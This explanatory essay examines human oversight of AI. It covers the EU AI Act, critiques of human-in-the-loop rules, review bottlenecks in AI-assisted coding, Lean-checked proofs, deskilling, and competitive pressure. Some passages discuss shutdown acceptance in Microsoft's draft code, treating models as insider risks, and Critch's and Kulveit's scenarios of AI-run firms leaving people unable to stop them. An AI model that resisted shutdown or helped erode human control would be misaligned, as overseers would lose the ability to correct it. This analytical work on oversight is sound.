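Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out what a supervisor must be able to do. It covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or assessing people's credit. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate for the system, they must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
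- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate. Separate checks are useful, but two people looking at the same pair of similar faces may still make the same mistake.

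Article 26 of the Act requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time per case. A company could therefore train its claims manager well, give her full authority to reject reports and still allow her only ten seconds for each, unless a regulator decides that "support" includes time.

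These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Most companies now have until December 2027, according to McClune (2026) in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*. McClune thinks the supervisor will usually be someone the company has employed before. Some companies have dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI, then rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. She cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that by 2029 companies will rehire 30% of employees replaced by AI if they don't change how they plan their workforces.

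McClune's article is an opinion piece, and Gartner's figure is only a forecast. But the kind of contract matters for supervision, because someone whose employer can end their contract next week may hesitate to stop an expensive system, even with the formal authority to do so. The people who oversee AI systems under Article 14 are workers, and the Act gives them duties and powers but little protection if they use those powers.

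### Green's case against human oversight

Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. He divided them into three groups.

| Approach | Documents | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | To take some part in the decision, or reconsider it on request |
| Emphasising discretion | 14 | To depart from the algorithm when they see fit |
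| Requiring "meaningful" input | 7 | To be able to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh everything relevant |

Ten of the 41 documents are about American risk assessment tools that Green chose because they were controversial, so the numbers don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

His first criticism is that the evidence doesn't support any of the three approaches. Much of this evidence resembles the experiments on reviewers described earlier. He acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

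His second criticism is that oversight rules make bad algorithms look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

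Green finds this contradictory. If a score never changes a sentence, judges have no reason to consult it. If it does change sentences, the court needed to know whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so, and the judge's freedom to ignore it doesn't show that it was. Green thinks an agency that trusts an algorithm only with frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

Oversight rules also shift blame down to frontline staff. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent Black man after a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said that "what failed was a horrible investigation". Yet according to Green, the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who bought such a system had more influence over the result than the detective did, so this is a good example of Elish's moral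 crumple zone.

The case only partly supports Green, though. A tool that is right 4% of the time could still be useful for suggesting whom to investigate, provided nobody treats a match as proof. Detroit's officers didn't do a check they could have done. Green would still ban police facial recognition altogether, because he also objects to its use for surveillance.

Green also opposes leaving decisions to machines. He proposes two-stage "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that any proposed human supervision works. It would then publish the justification, which would have to pass a public review before the agency could use the algorithm.

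This moves the main responsibility from front-line staff to the heads of agencies and gives the public a veto. It also rightly puts the burden of proof on agencies, which can now assume that their staff will catch errors. Proof would require comparing officials working alone, the algorithm working alone and the two together. Without results for officials working alone, an agency might reject a flawed arrangement and return to unaided officials who do worse.

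Public review could become a formality too. A city council that receives a 200-page justification is in much the same position as the claims manager with her 600-word report, though the council should have more time to read.

### A reply on behalf of Article 14

Defenders of Article 14 can accept most of Green's evidence and still deny that the article legitimises bad systems, because the Act requires more than human supervision of a high-risk system. The provider must also manage the system's risks, use suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. Supervision is meant to address the risks that remain after these measures.

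The Act also puts duties on designers, so if a control panel misleads its operators, as one did at Three Mile Island, the provider is at least partly at fault.

Another part of the reply is that supervisors do more than review single predictions. Green defines human oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction, and most of his evidence is about people second-guessing single cases. Under Article 14, supervisors are also meant to notice when the whole system is malfunctioning and stop it. Evidence that people judge single cases badly doesn't show that they are bad at spotting wider failures. Someone who can't tell which of two loan applicants will repay might still easily notice that the system has rejected everyone from one town for days.

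This is a good answer to the charge of legitimising flawed algorithms, but it doesn't answer Green's demand for proof. The Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible, and most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. The Act doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the supervisors catch. Regulators could address this by treating tests with planted errors as the normal way to show that oversight is effective. The two positions would then be fairly close, apart from Green's requirement for public approval.

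### Putting the machine in the loop

The rules described so far take the machine's work as given and add a person to it. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, disputes an assumption behind this approach, that more automation means less human control. The scale of automation that Sheridan co-wrote presents the two as opposite ends of one line. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman treats them as separate dimensions, each of which can be high or low, giving four combinations.

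| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano | Taking a picture with a digital camera |
| **Low human control** | A mousetrap | A car's airbag |

A modern camera focuses, sets the exposure and steadies the image by itself. The photographer still decides what to photograph and when, and usually has more control over the result than someone struggling with a manual camera. Shneiderman puts some devices, such as airbags, in a different category from the camera, because an airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it.

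The camera shows that high automation and high control are compatible, but it is an easy case. The photographer sees the picture immediately, knows whether they like it and can easily take another. None of this is true of the claims manager, who can't tell from a report whether a pipe burst. Image generators are also highly automated, but Vafa and colleagues found that people had trouble steering them. Designers can therefore aim for both, but adding automation doesn't by itself give people control. Shneiderman also writes mainly about users, and a camera's design gives no rights to the people in the photograph.

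*AI in the Loop* (2022), an announcement for a conference at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), objects that "human in the loop" suggests a system that basically runs without people and occasionally consults one. It reverses the phrase to "AI in the loop", meaning that a doctor or driver does the job and the AI assists. Russ Altman, a bioengineering professor who co-hosted the conference, argued that human control should be the default and that people should use autonomous systems only rarely.

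The new phrase is a useful reminder to ask whose job it is, but it doesn't change who can do what. A hospital could call its system an assistant and still discipline doctors who ignore it. Altman himself expected the speakers to disagree about whether engineers can turn "human-centered" into clear design principles. His default has also become less common since 2022, at least in programming.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, makes a harsher criticism. Tang says the human in the loop of AI feels like "a hamster in a wheel", running faster and faster with an illusion of engagement but no control over the wheel, which isn't heading anywhere.

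The comparison is unfair to some reviewers, who have real power to stop the process. An editor who stops approving segments stops the broadcast, just as a hamster that stops running stops the wheel. But Tang is right that this power doesn't include choosing the goal. Somebody can approve or reject thousands of posts a day without any say in whether the platform should try to keep people scrolling. In the terms of the EU's ethics guidelines, that person is in the loop but not in command.

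Tang wants citizens to be in command. In 2024, when Tang was minister, Taiwan's government texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers to ask about deceptive online advertising, including deepfakes. About 450 of the people who volunteered then discussed what to do in small online groups, and Taiwan went on to require platforms to verify their advertisers. The citizens helped set the rules for all advertisements without reviewing any themselves.

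### Who stays in charge

Companies and public figures discussed human control again in the autumn of 2026, often referring to humans in general. In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft places human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing tasks. It requires models to accept being shut down and to leave a task unfinished if they can finish it only by getting round a rule.

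Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train any models, and plans to use a revised version to guide its work from 2027. Even then, the code will only describe how a model should behave, so a company that relies on it would still need software to enforce the shutdown.

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He wanted a person authorised by the company to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). This is sensible security, but "human control" here mostly means control by the firm, because a customer who objects to what the model is doing to them cannot stop it.

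A dispute in November concerned whether humanity as a whole should stay in control of AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think people will hand decisions over to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person), and that in many cases they should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that he thinks AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that he distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

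Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes, but many uses of AI fall between them. An AI that decides one claim for unemployment benefit is completing a task. If it decides every such claim in a country, it is doing a good part of the work of government, possibly without anyone having chosen to hand that work over. "Keeping humans in charge" also doesn't specify which humans, so a single chief executive in charge of a superintelligent AI would satisfy the slogan. Amodei at least identifies the public as the people who should have the final say, by referring to democratic processes.

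Pope Leo XIV has been more specific about which decisions people should keep. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he told a group of AI scientists that people must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.

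The Pope is concerned both with the people who decide and with those whose lives and freedom are at stake. He thinks that many of the right ethical principles are already known and that the world mainly lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. The weapons conference three weeks later supports his view that institutions are lacking. It is less clear that the principles are settled, since governments that agree that human control is important still disagree about how much control a soldier needs.

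On 16 November, two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and the other on ethics, published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They would let low-risk uses of AI advance faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses. Reversibility is a useful addition because supervisors can still correct a mistake they notice late if its effects can be undone.

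DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary on the statement, asks whose agency the advisers mean. Their text suggests more than one answer. The advisers warn that individuals, organisations and societies are all becoming dependent on AI, and they want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them. This aim is about the power of a political bloc. It could help ordinary Europeans, because a regulator that can't test a system has to take its maker's word for how safe it is. But even if Europe built its own models and laboratories, a person refused a loan in Wiesbaden might still find no one at the bank who could explain why.

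## What limits human steering as machines get faster and better

Even if a law requires someone to supervise a machine, that person has limited time. As machines improve, they produce more than people can review, and some of their work becomes too difficult for people to follow. People also lose skills they no longer practise, and companies that keep people in the production chain may fall behind those that don't.

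### Checking 96 items out of 10,000

A reviewer who needs five minutes per item can check 96 items in an eight-hour day, which is less than 1% of the output of a machine that produces 10,000 items a day. Checking everything would take 105 reviewers, or more than 1,000 if the machine became ten times faster.

The reviewer can check a random sample instead. The chance that a sample of n items contains at least one faulty item is:

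chance = 1 − (1 − fault rate)ⁿ

If 1% of items have a certain fault, a sample of 96 has a 62% chance of including one of them. If 0.1% have it, the chance is only 9%. To get a 95% chance of including the rarer fault, the reviewer would have to check about 3,000 items, which takes 31 working days, and would still have to recognise the fault when they saw it.

However, these chances hardly depend on how much the machine produces. By checking 96 items, a reviewer can estimate the fault rate among ten million items about as well as among 10,000. A small team can therefore monitor the quality of a very large production chain and stop it if quality drops sharply. But the team can't protect individual customers this way. If 100 of the 10,000 items are faulty, the sample will contain about one of them, and the other 99 will go out.

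The reviewer can cover many more faulty items if software ranks the items by risk. If half of the faulty items are in the riskiest 1%, the same day's work covers about 48 of them instead of one. The ranking helps only with faults that show signs the software can detect, so it makes sense to keep part of the day for random checks.

### A company that doubled its code

In June 2025 the technology chief of a software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured by completed code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21. By comparing developers who used AI with colleagues in the same months, the researchers could attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. The rest of the increase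 occurred across all developers at once, so its cause is unclear.

The total number of changes rose 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, which implies that the number no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

People's reviews also became thinner. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

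Despite all this, the share of changes that undid an earlier change did not rise. This is reasonable evidence that the company didn't need a person to review every change. It is much weaker evidence about rare or slow-acting faults, because developers undo a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides against patching it. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they couldn't rule out security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it had many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools.

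Open-source projects show a less dramatic change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at AI-related code from 224 organisations. A second person reviewed about 80% of the changes that had no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

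### Much more code, slightly more software

If a company keeps people as a required step, extra machine output may accumulate while waiting for them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

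The researchers explain this with the idea of a weak link, where the slowest step limits the whole chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If we simplify their model to a single stage in which both inputs matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

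output = (½ × machine work⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

When machine work and human work are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the machine work raises output to 1.21, but even unlimited machine work raises it only to 1.26. At that limit, only more human work can raise output, and doubling it doubles output.

Human work in this model includes deciding what to build, reviewing code and preparing a launch, so the result doesn't show that review is the bottleneck. Developers may also be putting more code into each release. Demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A company with faster reviewers might therefore publish more apps that few people want.

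### When checking costs more than making

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model of this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and experience. They sort work into four zones, illustrated here with examples.

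| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: a short piece of code with a clear test | Runaway risk zone: a year of decisions by an AI purchasing agent |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: a hand-fitted suit | Pure tacit zone: a therapist's sense of when to stay silent |

It is worrying when machines do work cheaply but nobody can afford to check it. Companies may still use the machines, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

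In the insurance example, if 1% of the AI claims reports are wrong and each wrong one does $5,000 of damage, the average damage is $50 per report. A $20 check that catches 70% of the errors prevents $35 of damage, so it is worth doing. But if customers bear four fifths of the damage, the check saves the company only $7, and the company will be tempted to skip it. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies pay for such damage, so that careless companies can't undercut careful ones.

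But by the same arithmetic, once fewer than about 0.6% of reports are wrong, checking every one costs more than the damage it prevents, whoever pays. Reviewing a random sample would then be a better use of the reviewer's time, at least if no single error can do far more than $5,000 of damage.

Much of the model's pessimism comes from tying verification to human time. Catalini and colleagues hope that better monitoring tools will let experts check more, but they don't trust AI to check AI because of shared blind spots. In at least one field, however, computers have made checking much easier without relying on an AI's opinion.

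### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. In it, Alpöge describes working out how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work towards the right real setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He chose the direction, but much of the mathematics that followed went beyond what he had imagined the proof would need.

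The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone who read a line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 12 years to get through it. Yet mathematicians knew within about a day that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they established this:

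1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the Lean version of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the vetted statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the first step needed people to judge any mathematics. The others were mechanical, and anyone with a large enough computer could repeat them.

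The checkers can have faults too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that AI agents are very good at finding holes in them, and Lean's developers published two accounts of such faults in August 2026. One of the newer checkers comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under close human supervision. Lean's official checker had verified the new checker's own proof, and checkers written by other people also accepted the Riemann proof, so Claude's work wasn't approved only by a checker Claude wrote. A false result would get through only if all these checkers failed on the same proof.

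People still have to judge whether the computer has checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The example uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

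People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but easier than the intended one is more dangerous, because a proof of it passes every check. According to Xena, the Lean code that came with about 38 of 290 OpenAI results didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but anyone who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

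The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect because its statement is short and was already in Lean's standard mathematical library. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, is much harder to state. AI has proved it in Lean, but the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully. People may therefore also lose track of what an AI has proved, though probably later than they lose track of how it was proved.

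Knowing that a theorem is true is also different from understanding why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page explanation for human readers that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen assumptions that it didn't prove. Three days later, people at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of the Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, which our imaginary reader could finish in less than three weeks. Mathematicians can already use the result without understanding the proof, but someone choosing a promising direction for the next problem, as Alpöge did, needs to understand quite a lot.

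### Why few products come with a proof

A computer can check a proof only if someone has written down exactly what the proof should show. Engineers have done this for some software, including seL4, the core of an operating system. Langley (2026) notes in *We have proof automation now* that the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and building the software. He expects language models to take over much of the proof work.

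If proofs become easy to produce, the hard part will be stating what the software should do. A proof could show that an endlessly scrolling web page never crashes, even though the developer wanted numbered pages.

For many other products, nobody can write such a statement. Lean has no definition of a fair news script or a moving story. Other products depend on facts about the world. A computer could confirm that a claims report follows from the policy and the documents in the file, but not that the plumber told the truth about the pipe.

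People still have to judge this kind of work, but overruling the machine can do more harm than good if they are worse at it than the machine is. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that if designers use a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person who has to decide whether its decisions are acceptable has an impossible job.

People can steer a machine without following its reasoning if they can judge its results. A chess player who doesn't understand a computer's move can still see that the computer won the game. A company can let an AI plan its delivery routes and then measure whether parcels arrive sooner. People can steer this way when results come quickly, are easy to measure and do little harm if they are bad, but it isn't safe when the first bad result would be a disaster.

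### Skills that fade

Bainbridge made her remark in "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over is often the hardest part of the job, and automation gives the operator less practice at it, as was the case for the pilots of Air France Flight 447. So a more reliable system can require more operator training.

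She also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned the job by running the plant by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests that skill can fade even in experienced people. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced an AI system to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the system.

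The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier patients and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, as its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

But the researchers didn't assign patients or periods at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that differences between patients, seasonal effects or other trends could explain some or all of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills through AI. The original study is a good reason to measure skill loss elsewhere, but it's too weak to show how fast skills fade in general.

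AI may also stop people from acquiring the skills. Junior staff usually learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, which are the easiest for companies to automate. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite research in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. It will take years to find out whether this leads to a shortage of experts. Catalini and colleagues suggest that AI could help replace the lost experience by generating practice cases.

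Organisations can also make people practise. Airlines already send pilots to simulators to rehearse emergencies. A hospital could have its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, then use the AI to look for anything they missed, so that the practice doesn't harm patients. Reviewers can practise by looking for errors planted in the work they check.

Keeping up a skill takes time, and many skills aren't worth it. An accountant doesn't need to be good at long division. A skill is worth keeping if people need it when the machine breaks down or to notice the machine's mistakes. Doctors need to be able to spot adenomas for both reasons.

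### When a person slows the company down

A company can afford practice, samples and careful reviewers more easily if its competitors pay for them too. John Schulman (2023), a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed what may happen if they don't in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He assumed that AI does roughly what people intend and becomes better than them at almost every job. People would then have strong economic incentives to let AI run whole companies, because it can decide faster than they can and doesn't need the same motivation or pay. He thought militaries and governments might face the same pressure.

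He proposed a "leash" that would require an AI to ask a person before taking any consequential action, such as making a very large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, so the AI might need to teach them the background and even quiz them. This requirement is much closer to the tracing condition than an "approve" button is.

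Schulman called his own idea deeply flawed, partly because people would want to get rid of a leash that slowed things down. The delay depends on which decisions count as consequential. Suppose an AI makes 20 decisions in a row at one minute each, and a person needs half an hour to understand and approve one. The work takes 20 minutes without approval, 50 minutes if the person approves only the most important decision, and more than ten hours if the person approves them all. A company might accept the extra half hour, but a competitor without a leash would still be faster.

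In a 2021 essay on what he called the "production web", the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined how such competition could end human control without any single AI rebelling. In his story, companies first use AI to assist managers and then to replace them, including the chief executive. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Each does well by its own measures, but together they become so complex, and so necessary for everyday life, that people can't stop them even after realising that the companies are using up resources humans need to survive.

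"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to governments and culture. Institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests. Losing influence in one area may also weaken people's influence in others, because companies that no longer need workers can still lobby governments and sway public opinion.

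### Does losing the reviewer mean losing control?

These arguments go from the fact that people slow down a production chain to the conclusion that people will lose control of the economy. That inference takes several steps, and each could be wrong.

A company that drops a reviewer will do worse than its competitors if the reviewer was catching errors that would have cost it more than the review. If the reviewer was catching nothing, the company gets faster without losing any real control. Dropping a reviewer is dangerous when the reviewer catches errors that harm other people, as with the insurer's customers.

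Faster companies don't always win. Speed matters a great deal in share trading, but a family choosing a nursing home will probably care more about trust. The number of new apps also grew without an increase in total use, though one company may still have taken users from another.

However, the weak-link arithmetic supports the argument. When machine work is abundant and human work limits output, reviewers are very valuable, but a company can also gain a lot by doing without them. The software company that doubled its code did some of this within months, though it kept a human reviewer on about two thirds of its changes. It was following a target set by its own technology chief, so a company can reduce human review even without direct pressure from a competitor.

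There are also limits on the control people could keep as owners and voters if no company kept a person in the loop. In Critch's story, owners who order their company to slow down lose business to competitors that don't. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that voters' power may weaken when the state no longer depends on their work. This is the most troubling part of the case because it would apply even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

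But it is a forecast, and it holds only if AI replaces people in most of the roles that give them power. Countries that live on oil money offer a rough comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Several are autocratic, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests people have a better chance of keeping control if they set up the institutions for it before they lose their bargaining power.

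### Rules that bind everyone

The usual remedy for this kind of competition is a rule that applies to every company. An airline that flew with one pilot instead of two would save money and might undercut the others, but no airline can gain this advantage because regulators require two pilots on large passenger flights. Liability rules can have a similar effect while letting each company decide how to prevent errors.

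A country can't directly regulate how companies abroad make their products, but it can set conditions for selling them in its market, as the EU does with high-risk AI. Such conditions do less to constrain militaries, which don't need a foreign regulator's permission to use a weapon. A treaty could bind them, but the United States and Russia have opposed negotiating one on autonomous weapons.

Schulman also worried that such rules would end up protecting jobs instead of control. His example was the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. A rule that demands a person at every step would also leave many claims managers with only ten seconds for each report. Requiring evidence that human supervision works, as Green demands, would help.

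### Choosing what kind of AI to build

These arguments all assume that AI will develop mainly as a replacement for people. Unger and Narayanan (2026) reject this assumption in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*. They think that AI, like other technologies, can develop in several directions. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but think that too much research aims at replacing people, which they blame on economic incentives and the culture of computer science.

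One alternative Unger and Narayanan propose is the "white-box agent", which shows its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that a person can step in partway through. They ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents produce finished programs but no human-readable code. Programmers could then only accept or reject the result. Real programmers can read and change the code, and Unger and Narayanan want lawyers, doctors and scientists to have the same advantage. They also want agents to respond fast enough for a real conversation, since a person who waits 20 minutes for each reply is delegating rather than collaborating.

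To build white-box agents, developers need records of how professionals work, not just of what they produce. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records to replace the professionals. The same records could be used to build either white-box agents or AI that replaces professionals, so having them doesn't determine which one companies will build.

There is a commercial case for their alternative. If human work limits output, as Demirer and colleagues estimate, a tool that lets a reviewer properly check twice as much code could be worth more than another tool that writes code. Unger and Narayanan say that a small but growing number of businesses are coming to agree with them after disappointments with full automation. Narayanan also argued in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone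 out of work. If he is right, there is time for such tools to compete. But where a company can make more money by removing the reviewer, better tools won't be enough to keep human review in place without liability or a rule requiring it.

People may also be unable to follow how an AI did something even when every step is disclosed. All 17 million lines of the Riemann proof were public from the first day, but nobody could read them all. The 76,000-line version was more useful to people because someone had decided to shorten the proof after it was known to be correct. Companies could ask their coding agents to shorten finished work in the same way, and count the time a person needs to understand a piece of work as part of the effort it takes.
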